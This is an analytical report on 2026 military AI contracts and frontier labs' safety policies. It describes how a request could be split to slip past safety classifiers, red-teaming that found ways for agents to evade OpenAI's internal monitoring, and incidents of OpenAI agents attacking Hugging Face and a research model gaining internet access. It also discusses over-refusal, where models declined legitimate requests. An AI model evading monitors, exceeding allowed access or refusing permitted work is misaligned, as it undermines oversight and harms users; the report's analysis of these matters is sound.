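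## The terms that OpenAI, Google and others accepted

On February 27, 2026, the day Hegseth ordered Anthropic's designation, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Elon Musk's xAI had made its own deal a few days earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's worries about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company announced a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. But the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", a permission Anthropic had refused to give.

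OpenAI said it had stayed off classified networks until then because its safeguards were not ready. It published no test results to show what had changed. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

### The contract, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes parts of the contract. The last row below comes from an amendment that the company announced on March 2.

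| Subject | What the clause provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes, consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | Which protocols, and who may change them |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
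| Testing | AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems needs rigorous testing in realistic conditions, under the January 2023 version of directive 3000.09 | Who judges whether the testing was good enough |
| High-stakes decisions | The model will not take over decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |
| Private information | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Monitoring with some constraint, and data that anyone can buy |
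| Police work | None inside the United States, except as the law permits | Whatever the law permits |
| Surveillance (March 2) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies | Information about Americans that the military collects incidentally |

Most of the February clauses restate existing rules. Altman came close to acknowledging this when he wrote that the Pentagon already "reflects them in law and policy", in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). The weapons clause is narrower than OpenAI's public promise. The company says nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, with no exceptions, but the contract forbids this only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack.

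The testing clause is more useful. The Pentagon can change its own directive, but having the testing rule in a contract as well gives OpenAI grounds to object if the military skips the tests. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood in February, so later changes cannot weaken the limits. The published text supports this for the testing clause, which cites the directive by date, but the weapons clause refers only to "Department policy", with no date. In June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

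The surveillance language changed because of a public backlash. The first version covered only "private information", which would have left out location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman went back to Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, and they agreed on new wording within days. Altman told employees that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Neither side had formally signed the amendment as of March 3.

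A source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that every line of OpenAI's terms amounted to permission for whatever is technically legal. That is a fair summary of most of the February text, but the amendment's new ban covers purchased data about Americans, which the government can often buy lawfully. The ban opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could take to mean that it forbids only what those laws already forbid. But under that reading, the sentence about purchased data would add almost nothing.

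The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement. Poulson pointed out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had an active contract at the time with Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, describes it as $3.5 million for "AI platform training". The contract does not break the promise, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But Cyber Command and the NSA are closely linked, and Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to run both at once.

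### Filters, cloud servers and cleared staff

OpenAI relies less on these clauses than on three practical arrangements. Its models run only on cloud servers, never on a device such as a drone. It keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, which includes programs called classifiers that check for signs of forbidden use. OpenAI employees with security clearances also work alongside the military.

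OpenAI claimed that this gave its agreement more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI is probably right about technical control, because Anthropic could not see or block what military users did with Claude. OpenAI says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its limits because it runs and updates its classifiers.

This makes the Pentagon's case against Anthropic harder to understand. In March, Michael worried on a podcast about a rogue developer who might "poison the model" or teach it to ignore instructions, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not alter a model the Pentagon had installed, but OpenAI can update its filters while the military is using the model. Perhaps Michael trusted OpenAI more, or perhaps unpublished parts of the contract limit what OpenAI may change.

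Cloud-only deployment is a weaker safeguard than OpenAI suggests. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that must keep working without a radio link, but a drone with a working link could take directions from a distant server. A model that recommends targets to an officer needs no special device. By September ChatGPT was in use on Maven, the system through which the military had used Claude to generate targets in the war with Iran. None of OpenAI's published terms forbids using its models to generate targets.

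The cleared staff's job of helping the customer may conflict with their job of watching for misuse. A contract document that The Intercept obtained provides for OpenAI engineers to help government employees install and use the system, including at the commands that run military operations. Engineers working that closely with users may notice misuse, but they are there to make the product work. The inspection teams that visited the Navy's destroyers had the same problem. OpenAI also promised to involve cleared safety researchers, who are better placed to object, though they too work for the company that sells the model.

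### A lawful request that the limits forbid

Suppose a military analyst wants to know who keeps organising protests outside American bases. The Pentagon has bought phone location records from a data broker, and its lawyers have concluded that the analyst may use them. Fortune reported that the law on large-scale analysis of such data is unclear, but in this example the lawyers are right. The analyst asks the model to find every phone that was at three or more protests, match each one to a home address, and summarise its owner's public posts.

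Under the February wording, OpenAI would have had a weak case for objecting, because openly sold data is arguably not "private information" and a search limited to protests near bases is arguably not "unconstrained". The March amendment forbids the request because it bars deliberate tracking of Americans with commercially acquired data.

The analyst and the Pentagon's lawyers first decide whether the amendment applies, and they might describe the work as protecting bases rather than as surveillance. OpenAI's classifiers would then probably catch the request as phrased above. They could easily miss it if the analyst split it up, asking the model first to tidy a table of coordinates, then to match some addresses, and later to summarise some posts. Each step looks like routine office work, and a list of coordinates doesn't show whether the phones belong to Americans.

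Few people would find out. The analyst's superiors might know, and so might OpenAI's cleared employees if a filter raised an alarm, but secrecy rules would stop them from telling the public. The protesters could hardly sue over a search they didn't know about.

If OpenAI did discover a breach, it could end the contract, the only remedy it mentions in its own account. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, argued that only the freedom to walk away held the government to the terms, and that Anthropic had assumed it was free to do so too. That argument leaves out the filters, with which OpenAI could block a single request. This is much easier than cancelling a contract, and OpenAI would not have to prove a breach first.

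However, blocking military requests has become riskier since the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic in September. A filter that stops a lawful request could fit the court's broad definition of a supply chain risk. OpenAI would have a defence that Anthropic lacked, because the Pentagon agreed to let it keep control of the filters, but much would depend on wording that the public has not seen.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

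In September 2026 The Intercept published documents it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. One was modification P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 contract. It called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models built for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

A refusal rate is the share of a chosen set of requests that a model declines. For example, a test might contain 1,000 military requests, 50 of which break the developer's limits. If a cautious model refuses 45 of the forbidden requests and 105 of the legitimate ones, its refusal rate is 15 percent. If, after more training on ordinary military questions, it refuses the same 45 forbidden requests but only 5 legitimate ones, its rate falls to 5 percent. The model is then much more useful to the customer and enforces the limits as well as it did before.

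But a model that answered all the forbidden requests and refused 50 legitimate ones would also have a refusal rate of 5 percent, so the rate alone does not show whether a model is safe. A contract that requires a low refusal rate needs to specify which requests the model must still refuse.

Removing safety training is more drastic. The model would lose its tendency to refuse forbidden requests along with its mistaken refusals, and other habits learned in the same training, such as admitting uncertainty, could weaken. Filters are separate from safety training, so a model that almost never refuses can still run behind a classifier that blocks some of its answers.

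A military customer has good reasons to want fewer refusals. The consumer version of ChatGPT will not help rank targets for an airstrike, and Claude had turned down legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticised OpenAI's policy change in 2024, said in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". She may be right, but the document is equally compatible with the milder kind of retraining, because it gives no number and does not describe which requests the models should stop refusing.

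Whether OpenAI accepted the clause is in dispute. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language, and that the document looked like a draft from before the Pentagon removed the phrase at OpenAI's request. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

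There is some evidence against the denial. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase is not in any "active" contract, which would still be true if an earlier version had contained it. The February 27 contract has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. However, OpenAI's denial was flat, and an official may have sent the wrong file. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, though that does not affect what the documents contain.

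Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the phrase, so the documents are good evidence of what the military wanted. They also contain the clearest sign that its demands covered the model's behaviour as well as limits on its use. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the Pentagon gave way when OpenAI refused, in the same winter that it threatened Anthropic for refusing a different term.

OpenAI's record on unclassified systems is less reassuring. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were already available on those systems in February, and that all three companies had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military. Later that month, OpenAI wrote that it remained unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards". Both statements can be true if the safeguards OpenAI lifted were not the ones it considers key.

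### Google's terms and the May agreements

Google followed in late April. The reported terms of its contract come from The Information, whose report Reuters could not verify. They allow the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agree that, without adequate human supervision, the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons. Google's wording mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses do not, but "should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment.

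The larger difference is that Google must help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. It also has no right to veto lawful operations. If a Google filter blocked the analyst's search for protesters, the Pentagon could ask the company to change the filter. A research scientist at Google DeepMind criticised the deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

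Google defended its work for the government in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), saying it was proud to support national security as part of a "broad consortium" of companies. But in February it had left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported, so an internal check could still stop a military project, at least before Google had signed a contract for it.

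OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and Michael had said in March that he wanted to. If The Information's report is accurate, Google gave up control that OpenAI had kept. The Pentagon depended less on any single supplier by then, which probably weakened each new developer's bargaining position.

On May 1 the U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026) announced deals with seven companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined a few hours later. All eight may deploy AI for "lawful operational use" on networks that handle secret and top secret data. The announcement included no contract terms. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies were still finalising the details, and that the Pentagon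 had not disclosed when the models would arrive or what it was paying.

Reflection had not publicly released a model when the Pentagon chose it. One of its backers is an investment firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, according to KSL's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, a Reuters story. Reflection builds open models, which Michael described as a new effort for the department. Open models reduce dependence on any one supplier, but a customer with its own copy can run it without the developer's filters. The kind of protection OpenAI negotiated may therefore not exist for such models.

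Newer suppliers told Reuters that approval for classified networks now took less than three months, down from eighteen months or more before the break with Anthropic. Their estimates do not show whether officials dropped some checks or just reduced the time applications spent waiting. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish whether all eight companies had full authorisation when the Pentagon announced the deals.

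Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at a Georgetown University research centre, told DefenseScoop that the expansion was "long overdue". She expected much of the work to be paperwork, and thought that comparing several models would teach users how differently they behave. But she said the Pentagon had to train people to avoid delegating too much to the machine, a habit that Patriot crews had learned.

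### Who can check

A contractual ban works only if someone notices that the customer has broken it, and Anthropic had no way to notice. A filter acts when a request is made, so OpenAI's weaker wording combined with a filter could protect people better in practice than Anthropic's stronger wording did, at least against a careless or rogue user. This combination offers much less protection against a deliberate decision by the Pentagon's leaders, who can call a search lawful, split it into harmless-looking parts, or move the work to a supplier with looser terms.

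Outsiders also have to take OpenAI's word for all of this, because they cannot see the requests, the filters' settings or the number of alarms. The February 27 contract has a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on xAI and Google. That is weak evidence of a difference, because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified work. OpenAI could partly answer the objection without revealing any secrets by letting an independent laboratory run invented requests through the same classifiers and publish how many forbidden ones got through.

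In the 2025 contracts, all four developers also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon. They probably know those models better than anyone, but Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments.

Employees were another possible check. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 560 people at Google published a letter to Sundar Pichai hours before news of the classified deal broke. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* puts the number at more than 600, many of them from Google DeepMind. Google kept the deal, although a protest had led it to give up Project Maven in 2018. At OpenAI, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned over the Pentagon agreement. Classification makes such protest harder to sustain, because employees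 without a clearance cannot learn what the military does with their work.

Congress has more power to demand answers. On July 6 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) sent Hegseth ten questions and gave him two weeks to reply. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, whether their terms were identical, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies language that it had denied to Anthropic. She also asked about the use of purchased data on Americans and the incidental surveillance that OpenAI's amendment does not rule out. Two further questions were how the Pentagon checks the accuracy of targets that AI suggests and what tests it runs to compare the companies' models. The answers to those two are not in the May announcement or OpenAI's published terms.

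## Promises to pause, time for testing and the argument from competition

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, the company withdrew its best-known safety promise. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, but the version that took effect that day dropped this commitment. Anthropic's main reason was competition from other developers.

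### The promise and its exceptions, 2023 to 2025

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired certain dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. Claude 2 belonged at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

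Anthropic built a margin of safety into the tests. It tracked a model's growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in technique. It designed the tests to flag a model at one-sixth of the effective compute considered dangerous, and planned to repeat them every time effective compute quadrupled. A model just below the threshold for being flagged could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still reach only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

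In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the idea that another company's dangerous model would make its own acceptable, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would then loosen its rules only after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

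Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, kept the pause but widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge how high the total risk was and to press the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor could trigger the exception, which no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic put the exception in a footnote to a paragraph about how it would change the policy.

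The same version increased the burden of proof in another way, by requiring staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. In an online discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic objected that the final decision belonged to a chief executive with strong incentives to release. Another reader replied that the chief executive's role was limited to approving or rejecting a case that the model was below the threshold.

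In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time. That month it also narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained in the changelog of a later version of its policy that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. This is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply.

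| Version | Promise to pause | Effect of rivals' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release if safeguards are not ready | None, outside an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause training until the required security is in place | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | None that holds regardless of rivals | Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals are demonstrably careful |
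| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | The same |

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would keep its existing level 3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop thieves backed by a powerful state, became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic would not promise to follow them alone.

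Two promises to delay remain in an appendix, both for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it can match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive, which is the situation Anthropic expects.

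In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to inform the public. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades its own progress. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, must approve the report. Anthropic must commission an outside review only when a model is highly capable and the public report leaves out a lot.

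Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Some changes strengthened outside checks. In April it gave the Trust the power to request an external review and to approve the reviewers. In July it promised to disclose every redaction, but it also stopped showing the complete Risk Report to all staff with ordinary clearance. At least 200 employees now see it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions.

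The most technical of the July changes could matter most. Anthropic had struggled to define when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a large boost from AI does not count by itself if other factors slow research enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then continue. But this definition also determines when a model is highly capable, and so when the remaining promises to delay apply. If other factors offset the gain, a model could therefore double the speed of research without triggering those promises, unless it could also replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost.

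### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be vague. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Second, the federal government had shown little interest in regulating AI for safety. Third, no single company could put some of the future safeguards in place alone. Anthropic quoted a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

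The first reason draws on evidence of how the old rule worked, as one would hope from a company that is learning, but it does little to justify removing the pause. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, the old policy required it to act as though the model had, and it did so. Anthropic says the uncertainty mainly weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

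Most of the justification was about competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others kept going, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen". Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

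Williams and Freund assessed the change for GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They report a further reason for it, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could force a pause.

They reacted negatively at first but became more favourable. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They thought Anthropic had three options: honour the promise and fall behind, leave it in place and use the exception later, or drop it openly, which they preferred.

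They also listed serious objections. Without the promise, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and an actual pause would have warned the public more effectively than any report. Other companies might cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own rules without adding any transparency. Some people felt misled because Anthropic had let them believe the pause was binding, even though the exception had made it conditional since 2024. Anthropic would also be "grading its own homework" on most of its new duties.

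Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic could have made less demanding promises that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for the most capable models. This weakens their own case for the third option, because Anthropic could have dropped the pause without leaving so few firm commitments in its place. They also argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation.

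### Was the Pentagon involved?

No public evidence ties the rewrite to Hegseth's ultimatum. Neither Anthropic's explanation nor Semafor's report mentioned the Pentagon. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop limits on how the military used Claude, while the promise to pause concerned catastrophic risks from building and releasing new models. Removing that promise did not meet his demand, which Anthropic publicly refused two days later.

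The timing also makes a last-minute concession unlikely. Anthropic published a Roadmap and a first Risk Report along with the policy and had already begun trials of outside review, work that must have started well before the meeting. The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic since the autumn, so some influence is possible, but nobody has produced evidence of it.

There is better evidence that the old rules were about to become inconvenient. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, and two weeks later that threshold no longer existed. NASA and Thiokol had likewise raised their limit on O-ring erosion. But crossing Anthropic's threshold would have required a written safety case, not a pause, and Anthropic had just published a report on sabotage risk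 that partly served that purpose.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI had made its own exception for competition ten months earlier, in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks really had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. According to Fortune (2025), critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

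OpenAI's exception was tighter than the one Anthropic already had. It applied only after a rival had released something, and OpenAI promised to stay safer than that rival. Anthropic could act when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold, and had made no such promise. But any exception of this kind lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If each company may relax its standards to just above those of the worst, a single reckless release can lower standards across the industry, even if no other company acts recklessly.

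OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) committed it to halting further development of any model that reached the "Critical" level for any kind of risk until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI kept this rule, so after February 2026 its written commitment to stop was firmer than Anthropic's.

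### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the situation that worries Anthropic, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between the teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

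Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower's choice determines how much safety the leader can afford:

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − *d*, since it has to make up the gap in capability.
2. If the follower undercuts the leader by as little as possible, it wins and succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff is therefore almost *s* − *d*.
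3. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. Its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Undercutting does not pay as long as *s* − *d* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have while still winning. Armstrong and colleagues give this level as *d*/*e*, where *d* is the lead and *e* is the hostility, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the safety level. With a lead of 0.3 and complete hostility (*e* = 1), the safety level is only 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the hostility to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.6 and reduces the chance of disaster to 40 percent. If hostility falls to 0.3, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

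The number of teams matters because the leader's margin is usually smaller when more teams compete. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.9, the average lead is 0.3 with two teams and 0.15 with five. Under complete hostility, the average chance of disaster therefore rises from 70 percent to 85 percent. Surprisingly, the chance of disaster with two teams falls to 55 percent if neither knows its own capability or its rival's.

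Anthropic's surviving promises fit this model well. A developer with a large lead can be careful with little risk of being overtaken, so a promise to delay when clearly ahead is a small sacrifice. The promise to match careful rivals resembles the kind of agreement Armstrong and colleagues recommend for escaping the race.

But the model does not support Anthropic's central claim, that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If one of two teams left the race for good and the other knew it, the remaining team would have no competitor and could choose complete safety. With three or more teams, the leader's departure leaves the average risk unchanged, because the gap between first and second place stays the same on average. For Anthropic's claim to hold, its rivals must be less careful than Anthropic would be in their position, perhaps because they underestimate the danger. The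 model leaves out that possibility, since all its teams understand the risk and have the same preferences. Anthropic may be right about its rivals, but its argument then depends on a judgement about particular companies, not just on the existence of a race.

### Less time for tests

Testing takes time, so a company in a hurry has an obvious reason to shorten it. In 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it was now releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper checks to confirm that the quick tests still worked.

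A shorter test can be as good as a longer one, because software can now do in hours what took people weeks. The reports would be stronger evidence of drift if they showed that the shorter tests had missed something, or that testers had asked for more time and not got it.

Anthropic moved in the other direction in 2024. It disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, then lengthened the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six because the old schedule had encouraged rushed work. It kept the requirement to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate it quadruples in a little under five months, so in practice the interval may have grown by less than three months. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic still ideally wanted each round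 and the resulting decision finished within about a month. This is a convincing case of learning, because the people running the tests found a fault in the rule, Anthropic disclosed a small breach of it, and the change gave the testers more time for each round.

A harder problem is that some tests take longer than the gap between model releases. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people with dangerous biology. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Testers cannot solve this by working faster, because experiments with living cells cannot be rushed. Developers therefore have to either release models more slowly or make decisions without the best evidence.

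### METR's reviews and the OpenAI dismissals

Two reviews by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, gave outsiders a better view of the companies' practice. On October 20, 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

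METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and because of them it thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports Williams and Freund's worry about self-reporting, since anyone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view. The review also shows that a developer will sometimes let outsiders see unflattering evidence and publish their assessment of it. The old policy, with its promise to pause, had not required public outside reviews of this kind.

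METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* two days later. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used in July to watch AI agents working inside the company. They found several ways an agent could avoid it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. In these runs, a model improves through trial and error, often while using real tools, so they are among the places where an agent is most likely to try something unexpected. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

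Outside reviews like these depend on insiders who are willing to talk. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job.

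Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose work includes briefing an outside evaluator can still share more than the rules allow, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. The public record doesn't show what information the three shared or whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches before, so the matter remains unsettled.

Whoever is right, a researcher who is unsure what they may tell METR now has a strong reason to say less. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI could make employees less afraid to speak by publishing clear rules on what they may tell evaluators.

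### The pauses of August to November 2026

In the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down more visibly than they ever had under their earlier promises.

| Date | Company | What it stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The breach of Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model might be at the Critical level |
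| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | To improve security, alignment and filters against misuse |

Constellation Research's *OpenAI* linked the August pause to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Days earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page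 report.

Besides pausing, OpenAI moved its training into more secure environments. It kept many jobs on hold until they had moved, giving priority to safety work. It also began inspecting the internal activity of models as they produce each word or part of a word, and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

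OpenAI responded more strongly to the next incident, in September, which is some evidence against normalization. A research model gained limited internet access, which was apparently less serious than an attack on another company, but OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also introduced written safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

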